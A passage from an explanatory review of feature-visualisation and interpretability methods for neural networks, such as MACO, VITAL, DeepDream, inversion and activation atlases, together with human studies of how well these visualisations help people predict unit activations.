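where *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are the activations of two channels in a layer and the sum runs over all positions. These numbers describe which channels are active together, wherever in the image that happens. The diversity term is the negative of the similarity between the images' lists of *G* values, so the program gets a higher total by making them less alike.

In one case, the diverse pictures suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur, because some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The ordinary method had produced a picture with eyes and downward curves, which alone might have led a reader to conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. The dataset examples broadly confirmed the fur interpretation, and even included a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

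Because the term pushes images to differ, it can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and may separate the images in ways that do not match real categories. It cannot produce a single theme for a unit that responds to several unrelated things.

### MACO: fixing the amount of detail

Deeper networks caused a new problem. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used Olah and colleagues' method to make pictures for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer. On average, the pictures contained far more fine detail than photographs do. The researchers had not seen this in older networks, and random transformations did not fix it.

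Their method, MACO, removes the program's control over the amount of detail. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its stripes. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and lets the program change only the phases:

*x* = *F*⁻¹(*r* · e^(*i*φ))

Here *r* stands for the fixed magnitudes and φ for the adjustable phases. People recognise objects mainly from the phases, so the program can still draw a shark or a flower by lining up the waves differently. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to adjust, and the only transformations needed are random crops and added noise.

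Fel and colleagues tested whether six other classifiers recognised each picture's intended class. Depending on the networks, the classifiers recognised 48% to 97% of MACO's pictures and 20% to 64% of those from the older method. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and noise, the average class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the pictures became less like real images of the class.

The fixed magnitudes are also a mild prior. The image for a unit that detects very fine texture must have the same average magnitudes as the image for every other unit. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may need to depart from natural magnitudes to show everything a network uses, including the misleading cues it has learned.

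### VITAL: matching real activations

MACO still maximises activation, which encourages repetition, because ten eyes may activate a channel more than one eye does. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead makes an image whose activations in each channel have the same distribution as those of real reference images. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the image patches that activate it most.

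To compare two distributions, the program sorts both lists of activations and averages the squared differences between values of the same rank. Suppose a channel has activations of 0, 1, 0 and 6 at four positions in a real image, and 5, 0, 5 and 5 in the generated one. Sorted, these are 0, 0, 1, 6 and 0, 5, 5, 5. The squared differences are 0, 25, 16 and 1, which average 10.5. The difference is large because the generated image repeats a pattern that occurs only once in the real one. If the generated image's activations were 6, 0, 0 and 1, the difference would be zero, because sorting discards their positions.

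Matching alone would also copy irrelevant background, such as grass in the reference images for a unit that detects animals' ears. VITAL therefore weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the chosen unit's activation, which reduces the influence of the grass if it contributed little.

Görgün and colleagues tested whether ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, correctly classified pictures made to activate its units. It assigned the intended class to 99.9% of VITAL's pictures but only 29% of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, correctly classified 67% of VITAL's pictures, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs.

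The comparison with MACO depends heavily on the setup. In Fel and colleagues' tests, which used different networks and larger images, other classifiers recognised most of MACO's pictures. VITAL also has an advantage in such tests because it starts with real photographs of the right class. Its pictures could show what the class looks like even where the network relies on only part of that appearance, unless the weights correct for this. Because it starts with photographs, VITAL is closer to dataset examples on Olah and colleagues' scale than MACO is.

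### Sampling from reweighted natural images

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in May 2026, drops the search for a single best image. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how the whole range of natural images would change if images that activate a unit became more common. Their formula is

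*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) exp(β*s*(*x*)) / *Z*

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of image *x* among natural images, and *s*(*x*) is the activation it causes. β sets how strongly activation counts, and *Z* makes the new probabilities *q*(*x*) add up to 1. When β is 0, *q*(*x*) equals *p*(*x*), and when β is 1, each extra point of activation multiplies an image's probability relative to other images by about 2.7.

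The table applies the formula to an invented example with four kinds of image.

| Kind of image | Natural share | Activation | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 | Share at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the feature | 90% | 0 | 29.5% | 0.4% | almost 0 |
| With a weak form of it | 9% | 2 | 21.8% | 2.2% | almost 0 |
| With a strong form of it | 1% | 5 | 48.7% | 97.4% | 12% |
| Noise that happens to activate the unit | one in a trillion | 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 88% |

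Plain activation maximisation would select the noise, because it has the highest activation. At β = 2, nearly all the samples are natural images with a strong form of the feature. At β = 5, activation is weighted so heavily that the noise dominates the samples. β therefore sets the balance between natural appearance and activation.

Zhou and colleagues chose the exponential because, of all the distributions with a given average activation, it departs least from the distribution of natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *q*(*x*) log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)). The set of dataset examples above a cutoff departs further for the same average activation. It also changes abruptly, because raising the cutoff slightly removes some images entirely.

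Nobody can list *p*(*x*) for every image, so the method uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting with noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the program estimates the finished image, calculates how to raise the unit's activation on it, and changes the image slightly in that direction. Nguyen and colleagues had already described a similar update, with one term for activation, another for realism, and random noise for variety.

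Zhou and colleagues tested the method on DINOv3, a recent vision model. They targeted features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations in terms of a few learned features. They adjusted each method to reach similar activations. On 100 features, their images scored higher than MACO's on two automatic measures of image quality, and four human raters also found them clearer. However, a diffusion model learns to produce high-quality images, so the automatic scores are weak evidence about the features.

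In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues rewarded images for matching a fixed text description while keeping the feature's activation between about 16 and 18. The content of the images changed considerably as the reward took effect. Their main method therefore avoids text descriptions, but it still depends on the diffusion model. They accept that this may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural ones that are relevant to the network. The method is also slower and needs more memory than activation maximisation.

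### Text passages for units in language models

Gradient ascent suits images because a pixel can become slightly brighter. A language model's input is a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token passages, far too many to try.

The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a program could adjust those lists by gradient ascent. But an adjusted list usually won't match the list for any real token. Replacing it with the nearest real token's list may lose most of the activation, much as rounding every pixel to black or white could spoil an optimised image.

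Researchers therefore mostly return to dataset examples. They run a large collection of text through the model, record the unit's activation at every token, and display the passages with the highest values. Shading each token by its activation shows where in the passage the unit was active, which a cropped photograph does not.

The shading does not show why the unit was active there. Suppose the darkest token in every passage is "sentenced". The unit might respond to that word, to criminal trials or to punishment in general. The cause may also be an earlier, unshaded word, because attention brings in information from preceding tokens. A researcher can test this by changing one word at a time and rerunning the model. If "The judge sentenced him" activates the unit but "The author sentenced him" does not, "judge" matters even though it has no shading.

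## Picturing a whole layer at once

Pictures of single units become impractical when a layer has hundreds of channels, and they don't show how units act together. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, maximising the sum of a "black and white" unit and a "mosaic" unit produces a black-and-white mosaic. Researchers have therefore also made pictures from all of a layer's activations.

### DeepDream

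DeepDream starts with any image, usually a photograph, and strengthens whatever is already active in a chosen layer. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, were the first to describe it. The program uses gradient ascent to maximise the sum of the squared activations over every unit in the layer:

*x*ₘₐₓ = arg max Σᵢ *a*ᵢ(*x*)²

Squaring gives more weight to units that are already active. If one unit has an activation of 3 and another has 1, raising the first by 0.1 adds 0.61 to the sum, while raising the second by the same amount adds only 0.21. A unit at zero has no influence on the next step. If part of a cloud looks slightly like a bird, each step increases the activations for birds by making the cloud more bird-like, and after many steps a detailed bird appears.

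Google's published code, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, starts with a reduced copy of the photograph and enlarges it three times, by a factor of 1.4 each time. It takes ten steps at each of the four sizes, so patterns form at several scales. Before each step, it shifts the image randomly by up to 32 pixels.

DeepDream adds strokes and simple ornaments to an image when applied to lower layers, and whole objects when applied to higher ones. It therefore gives a rough idea of how complex a layer's features are, but not a full list of them. The result also depends on the starting image. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, while leaves produced birds and insects. The program can start with random noise instead, but the strongest activations still dominate.

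A strong activation is not necessarily an important one. Rescaling the weights, as described earlier, can make a unit's activation ten times as large without changing the network's output. Its squared activation is then 100 times as large, so the unit would have much more influence on the image DeepDream produces.

### Inversion

Inversion starts with the activations that one image produces in a layer, and looks for an image that reproduces them. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used this objective:

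*x*ₘᵢₙ = arg min [ ‖Φ(*x*) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ*R*(*x*) ]

Here Φ₀ is the original image's list of activations and Φ(*x*) is the list for the new image. *R* is a regulariser that penalises extreme pixel values and sharp differences between neighbours. The program starts with random noise and has no access to the original pixels.

For example, suppose a layer has a single unit that adds two neighbouring pixels. If the pixels are 0.2 and 0.8, the activation is 1, but any other pair that adds up to 1 gives the same activation. With the smoothness penalty, the reconstruction is 0.5 and 0.5. The layer has kept the total brightness but lost the edge between the pixels. The evenness of the reconstruction comes from the penalty, not from the original image.

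Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every stage of a network much like AlexNet, using 100 photographs. The first few stages gave nearly perfect copies. Reconstructions from the later convolutional layers were increasingly blurred but still recognisable. The fully connected layers gave arrangements of parts similar to those in the original. For example, a photograph of a flamingo came back as several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different sizes and positions. These layers had evidently kept information about which parts the image contained, but had lost much of the information about where they were.

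Some of the blur may come from the method. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a smoothness penalty ten times as strong for the middle stages as for the first, and 100 times as strong for the last, because this made the pictures easier to recognise. With a much weaker penalty, the program matched the deep activations more closely, but the images hardly looked natural.

The reported errors are also easy to misread, because they compare activations instead of pixels. They are given as percentages of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs. The average error was 10% for the first stage and 8.5% for the last, even though the first gave a near-perfect copy and the last only a rough sketch. The last stage has only 1,000 numbers, which many different images can reproduce. Making several reconstructions from different starting points gives a better idea of what the layer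 has discarded.

A faster approach is to train a second network, called a decoder, to turn activations back into images. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, recovered an image's colours and rough outlines even from the network's final class probabilities. But a trained decoder, like a learned image prior, may add plausible details that don't come from the activations.

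### Inversion on recent models

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) used decoders to compare two vision encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Vision encoders are networks that turn images into features for other systems to use. The two have the same architecture, but SigLIP learned only to match images with text, while SigLIP 2 also learned to write captions and fill in hidden parts of images, among other tasks.

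The researchers trained the decoders on 115,000 photographs and tested them on others. Reconstructions from SigLIP 2 were closer to the originals than those from SigLIP at all four image sizes, from 224 to 512 pixels wide. They concluded that training on image-based tasks preserves more of the image. This is plausible, but the training data also differed, since SigLIP learned from English text only and SigLIP 2 from text in many languages. The researchers also measured closeness with two other encoders, which may give a high score to a picture with the right objects but the wrong details.

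Decoders can also show the effect of changing the activations. Allakhverdov and colleagues calculated a single matrix from SigLIP 2's features for 1,024 images and for copies with red and blue swapped. When they multiplied a new image's features by this matrix at every position, the decoder produced the image with red and blue swapped. SigLIP 2 therefore stores these colours consistently across images, which inverting one image at a time would not have revealed.

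A language model that receives images through an encoder cannot recover details that the encoder has discarded. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the SigLIP encoder in Gemma 3, an open-weight model that processes images and text, reduces each image of 896 by 896 pixels to 256 tokens. Allakhverdov and colleagues did not test images of this size, so their results do not show which details Gemma 3 loses.

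Inversion also works on language models, even though tokens are discrete and can't be changed gradually. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) gave every token in the vocabulary an adjustable score at each position in the text. Their program converts these scores into the lists of numbers that the model takes as input, and adjusts the scores until the layer's activations match the target.

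Onoo and colleagues then added noise to the target activations of vision and language models, and found that they could often still recover the input. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an older image classifier, they recovered images accurately even when the noisy activations were only weakly correlated with the originals (0.3). A good reconstruction shows that the activations contain information about the input, but the network may not use it.

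### Activation grids and the activation atlas

An activation grid shows what a layer detects in each part of one image. At each position in a convolutional layer, the activations of all the channels form a list of numbers, or vector. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) makes a feature visualisation for each vector and arranges the pictures in the same layout as the image. For a photograph of a Labrador, one picture might show a floppy ear. The area of each picture can show how strong the activations are, as measured by the length of the vector.

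The grid involves no averaging, but each small picture represents hundreds of activations. If a layer detects both fur and an ear at the same position, the picture mixes them. The grid also covers only one image.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, combined activations from many images into a single map. They made an atlas of a layer of InceptionV1 in five steps:

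1. Run one million training images through the network and record the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. Use UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar vectors close together, to give each of the million vectors a point on a flat map.
3. Divide the map into a grid of cells.
4. Average the original vectors of all the points in each cell.
5. Make a feature visualisation for each average and display it in its cell.

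For the last step, the usual objective is the dot product of the average vector *v* and the new image's activation vector *h*. But this can reward a long vector that points in the wrong direction. Carter and colleagues put more weight on direction:

(*h* · *v*)^(*n*+1) / (‖*h*‖ ‖*v*‖)^*n*

Suppose *v* is (3, 4). An image with activations (10, 0) has a dot product with *v* of 30, and one with activations (3, 4) has a dot product of 25, so the usual objective gives a higher score to the image that activates just one of the two units. With *n* = 1, the scores become 18 and 25, and the image whose activations match *v* scores higher.

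Across an atlas of a middle layer, the images changed from animal heads to fur, then to legs, bare ground and water. Text, people and fruit had their own regions. Carter and colleagues also labelled each cell with the class its activations most supported. They estimated this support by multiplying each activation by the rate at which it raised the class score.

The researchers used these labels to predict what would fool the network. In a map comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side resembled the red stitching of a baseball, and its activations supported "baseball" most of all. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches, for several pairs of classes, on 1,000 images each. The patches produced the intended wrong answer in about two images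 out of five, or one in two when placed in the best corner at the best size. This is good evidence that those cells showed something the network uses. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the atlas, because the researchers chose the patches by hand and did not find one for every pair of classes.

The averages can also mislead. Suppose a cell contains equal numbers of vectors near (10, 0) and (0, 10). Their average is (5, 5), which may be far from the activations of any real image, yet the atlas would show a picture for it. Grouping the original vectors with a clustering program would keep the averages closer to real activations. Carter and colleagues tried this but found the pictures harder to interpret.

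Large cells can also hide a rare feature in an average. The atlas contains only what the sampled images activate, so it may miss a combination of units that appears only in unusual inputs. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often enough to cover their data, but more samples of the same kind of image would not solve this problem.

### Projections to two dimensions

A projection shows each input as a point, without a feature visualisation. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016) recorded a hidden layer's activations for 2,000 test images and placed them on a plane with t-SNE, an older method similar to UMAP. t-SNE gives each pair of points a similarity that falls quickly with distance, and arranges the points so that the similarities on the page match those between the activation vectors. Pairs that are far apart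 have similarities near zero, so the exact distance between them has very little effect on the layout.

The researchers coloured the points by class and counted how many of each point's six nearest neighbours on the page belonged to the same class. In a fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers, the average share in the last hidden layer rose from 21% before training to 67% after. The first hidden layer reached 53% after training, so the classes were easier to tell apart in the last layer.

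The plot also unexpectedly showed two clusters for each digit, one for dark digits on a light background and one for light digits on a dark background. Rauber and colleagues suspected that this difference made the task harder, so they converted the images to pictures of edges, which look similar in both cases. Training on these raised the fully connected network's accuracy by about four percentage points, from 77.4%, and a convolutional network's by 0.65 points, from 93.8%. The double clusters also disappeared, which supports their explanation.

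In another kind of plot, each point is a unit. Rauber and colleagues defined the distance between units *i* and *j* as

*d*ᵢⱼ = 1 − |*r*ᵢⱼ|

where *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between their activations over the sample. Two units that always rise and fall together have a distance of 0, and so do two that always move in opposite directions. For these plots, the researchers used a method that tries to preserve all the distances. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the units most useful for recognising an 8 were close together after training, but scattered before it. This shows that the units had related activity, but not that they were connected.

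No flat projection of a layer can preserve every distance. At most three points on a page can be equally far from one another, while in a layer of 512 units, 513 points can be. If ten classes are equally far apart in the layer, a plot has to place some closer together than others. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which applies UMAP to measurements other than activations, also warns that the method loses large-scale structure and spreads points out too evenly. The number of points in an atlas cell is therefore a poor measure of how densely the original vectors were packed.

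Rauber and colleagues found that outlying points could appear or vanish when t-SNE started from a different random arrangement. They recommend measuring how well a plot preserves neighbourhoods before interpreting it. They also note that clearly separate classes indicate an easy classification task, but overlapping classes do not prove that the task is hard, because the projection may have caused the overlap.

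### Comparing one layer with the next

Rauber and colleagues also connected each image's points into a trail across the four hidden layers of a network for handwritten digits. To keep the plots comparable, they started every layer's projection from the same arrangement. The trails showed that most clusters had already formed in the first hidden layer and became tighter in later ones. But a trail shows only that the network's activations for an image changed, not which weights caused the change.

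Atlases have the same limitation. In one layer of InceptionV1, sand and water appeared in separate cells that both supported the class "sandbar", and in a later layer they appeared together. The later layer may combine the two earlier features, but the atlases would look the same if that layer relied on another feature that usually occurs with them. UMAP also arranges each layer separately, so a cell's position in one atlas can't be used to find related cells in the next.

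Inverting two successive layers can show what the second has discarded, but different calculations can discard the same information. For example, a unit that adds two pixels gives the same reconstruction as one that adds them and doubles the result. DeepDream reveals even less about the calculation, because it only strengthens the activations that the earlier layers have produced. A researcher has to examine the weights between two layers to find out how the features of one produce those of the next.

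## What people can predict from feature visualisations

Researchers make feature visualisations for people to look at, so one way to judge them is to test what people can do with them. Someone who knows what activates a channel should be able to predict how it will respond to a new photograph. Researchers had used activation maximisation for about eleven years before anyone seems to have tested this for units inside a network.

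### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran their test on InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. Nine reference images showed what activated the channel most, and nine others showed what activated it least. The references were either synthetic images, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or other photographs. In a third condition, participants had no references. The program revealed the right answer after every trial.

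Ten people who already knew about convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right in 82% of trials with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, people were also more confident and gave their correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average than with synthetic images.

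Correcting for guessing doubles the gap between 82% and 92% accuracy. If a person knows the answer in a share *k* of the trials and guesses between two options in the rest, their accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. An accuracy of 82% therefore corresponds to knowing the answer in 64% of trials, and 92% to knowing it in 84%.

A second experiment used 80 channels and had 23 participants, 13 of them new to the subject. With the same 18 references, people scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. With just one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they scored 64% and 73%, respectively. The experts did no better than the newcomers.

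One objection is that photographic references were easier to compare with the test images because those were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to understand how a network behaves on natural images. This is a good answer for anyone who wants to predict a network's response to photographs, but the synthetic images could still show more accurately what the channel responds to, even if people find them hard to use.

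The synthetic images also activated their channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. To remove this difference, the researchers tried stopping the optimisation early, but the resulting images showed hardly any meaningful features.

In the first experiment, people did only slightly better on channels picked out as easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones. This comparison matters because published examples of feature visualisation may be unusually clear. Nine of the 45 channels had been picked out this way, either by Olah and colleagues or by the researchers themselves. Other differences between channels were much larger. For one channel, only four of the ten people chose correctly with synthetic images, but nine did with photographs. For another, it was the other way round.

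### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

The usual argument for synthetic images is that they isolate the cause of an activation, whereas photographs also contain other things. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues reasoned in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) that people who know the cause should be able to predict how the activation changes when part of an image is removed.

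They took photographs that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, with a plain square covering 16% of each copy. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. If a channel responds to dogs' heads, for example, the right choice is the copy where the head is still visible.

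The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed the answers of the 250 who passed their checks, with 50 in each of five conditions. The test covered 18 channels. People with no reference images were right 60% of the time, and people with nine synthetic images were right 68% of the time (the paper also gives this as 67%). Accuracy was 66% to 67% for people shown photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. People without reference images did significantly worse than the other four groups, which did not differ significantly from one another.

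People can beat 50% without references because channels often respond to the main object in a photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues found that always choosing the copy with more of the main object visible would have scored 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer area. People who saw the synthetic images therefore scored only about five percentage points higher than these rules, which use no information about the channel.

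Carelessness is unlikely to explain the participants' low scores, because the two lead researchers also did the task and scored only one to six points higher. The design of the task may have contributed. A square that covers 16% of a photograph will often hide both a dog's eyes and much of its face, so the experiment could not show whether synthetic images help people tell these apart. People also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. The result is good evidence against a large advantage for synthetic images, but the experiment could have missed a smaller or finer one.

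The same team repeated the earlier experiment online with 260 people, who scored 65% with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. Photographs therefore clearly helped more than synthetic images when people compared whole images, but apparently not when they had to identify the part that matters. This may be because people in the first task relied partly on overall resemblance, which doesn't help when both options are copies of the same photograph.

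### Nine networks of different sizes

All these results came from InceptionV1, a network from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task with two photographs to compare nine networks. The smallest was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. Larger networks might have been easier to understand, because they have more units and might not need to use one unit for several features.

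The researchers tested 84 randomly chosen units from each network, with 30 people for each unit. More than 1,900 people took part, and 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network, and no network was easier than InceptionV1. People scored slightly lower on the newest designs.

The researchers made synthetic images for seven networks, and in all seven these were less helpful than photographs. The researchers left out the two vision transformers because they did not trust the available method for them. One of the seven networks had extra training to resist adversarial examples. Its synthetic images were more helpful than those of the ordinary version, as earlier work had suggested they might be, but photographs still gave higher scores.

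These scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two test photographs were among the most and least activating in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, the researchers also used less extreme test photographs, starting with ones from the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more than 99% of others do. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographic references, and almost to the level of guessing with synthetic ones. The references were as extreme as before, so people had evidently learned little from them about photographs that activate a unit strongly but are not among the very strongest.

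### User studies of MACO and VITAL

The synthetic images in these experiments all came from Olah and colleagues' method or an adaptation of it. Fel and colleagues have since developed MACO, which fixes the amount of fine detail in an image, and report an improvement in their own study of 174 participants. Görgün and colleagues developed VITAL, which imitates the activations of real images, and tested it with 58 participants.

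The VITAL study had three parts. In the first, participants saw the name of a class and rated from 1 to 5 how well a synthetic image represented it. In the second, they rated how well an image for a unit inside the network matched real image patches that activate the unit. In the third, they described an image without knowing its class, and a language model measured how close the description was to the class name. VITAL did best in all three. It received many more ratings of 4 or 5 than the other methods, and its median similarity score in the third part was more than 0.2 higher, on a scale where identical meanings score 1.

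This is convincing evidence that people recognise what VITAL's images depict, but weaker evidence that they understand the network, because none of the three parts asked them to predict an activation. VITAL also has the same advantage here as in the tests with classifiers, because it imitates real images. This advantage matters most in the second part, where participants compared VITAL's image for a unit with the kind of patches it had imitated.

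Görgün and colleagues ran a second study, based on the one for MACO, in which participants chose between options. VITAL again did better than the other methods.

### Finding the answer by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task with two photographs. A participant can often solve it by working out what the unit does *not* respond to. For example, if the weakly activating references all show corn and so does one of the test photographs, the participant can pick the other one without knowing what it has in common with the strongly activating references.

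Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants had already described this strategy in interviews. To measure its effect, Colin and colleagues repeated the task for two networks from the 2023 study, ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, at about position 25,000 of 50,000. People can learn little or nothing from these photographs about what activates the unit, so participants who relied on them should have scored 50%.

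Sixty-two people scored 60.0% for ResNet50 over 2,480 trials, and 46 people scored 53.6% for ViT-B/32 over 1,840 trials. Both results are significantly above chance. The earlier scores therefore overstate understanding, and by different amounts for different networks.

| | ResNet50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
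| Difference | 23 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ResNet50 had the higher score in 2023. Colin and colleagues subtract the control score from each network's score and conclude that the order reverses. But a control score of 60.0% leaves room for a gain of at most 40 points, while one of 53.6% leaves room for 46.4. As a share of the possible gain, the two networks are almost equal. The control shows that the 2023 scores can't be used to rank these networks, but it doesn't establish which one is easier to understand.

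### Which earlier results hold up

This criticism weakens comparisons between networks more than comparisons of two displays on the same network. Borowski and colleagues tested synthetic images and photographs on the same channels, so people could use elimination in both conditions. Elimination may have been easier with photographs, since a weakly activating photograph is probably easier to recognise than a weakly activating synthetic image. But participants also scored higher with photographs when they saw only strongly activating references and so couldn't use this kind of elimination. The finding that photographs are more helpful therefore stands.

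The 82% and 92% figures are less reliable because elimination probably raised both. The condition without references could not have revealed this effect, because it removed the weakly activating images along with the other reference images.

The 2021 experiment on covered photographs found that synthetic images had no substantial advantage over simpler displays. The problems above do not affect that conclusion, because the experiment used no weakly activating references, took both options from the same photograph, and measured how well people did without help. VITAL's choice test also compared methods, so different starting points for different networks matter less there.

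The claim that scale brings no improvement is now much less certain. Zimmermann and colleagues based it on small differences between nine networks, and the control scores of the only two networks that Colin and colleagues checked differ by 6.4 points. A difference of that size could hide a real improvement or create a false one. The advantage of photographs within each network is more certain, as is the drop in accuracy for less extreme test photographs. Part of that drop may occur because less extreme photographs probably look less like the weakly activating references, which also makes elimination harder.

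### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two new tasks, which test whether people can predict where in an image a feature is active and whether they can describe the feature. They used these tasks to compare six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from labelled images. The other four, all about the size of ViT-B, were foundation models, which learn from very large datasets and serve as a basis for many applications. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text.

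The researchers tested features found by sparse autoencoders instead of individual units. To choose comparable features, they used the same 559 photographs for every network and selected the three features that contributed most to the network's classification of each photograph. This gave 1,677 trials per network. Some features were selected for several photographs, so each network had between 545 and 1,305 different features.

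For each feature, participants saw a synthetic MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature was active. The study therefore doesn't show how much the MACO image contributed. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) found that heatmaps alone were good enough for identifying biases in simple cases but of little use for understanding a model in complex ones.

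In the first task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be. The program compared each click with a heatmap for that photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and *m* the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is

*s* = 0.5 × *p*/*m*, if *p* is less than *m*

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*), otherwise

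A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the highest value scores 1. Suppose a feature is active in a small area, so that 80% of the pixels are below average. A click on a pixel with a higher value than 90% of pixels then scores 0.75. If the activity is more spread out and only 60% of pixels are below average, a click on a pixel of the same rank scores 0.875.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level, but the expected score for random clicking is 0.75 − 0.5*m*, which is 0.35 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. The scale therefore somewhat disadvantages features that are active in a small area. These features still did best, so the scoring does not explain their success.

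In the second task, participants briefly described the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. For plausibility, they used CLIP to measure how well a description matched the most active part of each of the nine photographs. On this measure, descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19, and the highest scores were about 0.35. For agreement, they used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

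The researchers recruited about 440 people and analysed roughly 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed the checks.

| Network | Pointing (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labelled images) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labelled images) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
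| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on pointing, plausibility and agreement. When six other models that match images and text replaced CLIP as the judge of plausibility, ViT-B still came first among the five networks of its size and SigLIP last.

The pointing result is less stable. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B fell to 73.8, DINOv3 to 72.4 and CLIP to 72.2. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 and CLIP shrank from more than six points to less than two, and ViT-S dropped below both. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind, at 64.9 and 57.8.

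The pointing task may also have a weakness like the one that Colin and colleagues found in the older task. They did not test how well people do without seeing an explanation of the feature. In the 2021 experiment, people could do better than chance by assuming that the main object mattered. Someone who always clicks on the main object might do well here too, and better on some networks than on others. ViT-B would benefit if training on labelled objects had given it more features that follow object outlines. This is less of a problem for the description task, in which ViT-B also beat the foundation models.

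These results leave the effect of scale unclear. Only ViT-S and ViT-B are two sizes of the same design, and the larger, ViT-B, did better on pointing and agreement but not on plausibility.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that how well people can interpret a network is unrelated to how well it performs. They found no significant correlation between interpretability and accuracy in classifying images, dividing them into regions or grouping the parts of an object. But six networks are too few to rule out a relationship. Even a correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and performance at dividing images into regions was not statistically significant.

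Scores were more clearly linked to how concentrated the features were. Networks whose features were active in small areas scored higher on pointing, plausibility and agreement, with rank correlations of 0.91, 0.99 and 0.82. A small active area may help by giving people something definite to look at. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, scored higher than DINOv2 on all three measures. With so few networks, though, another difference between them could explain the results.

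### Confidence and accuracy

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a network's features. They were most confident about DINOv2, which ranked last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across the six networks, confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement.

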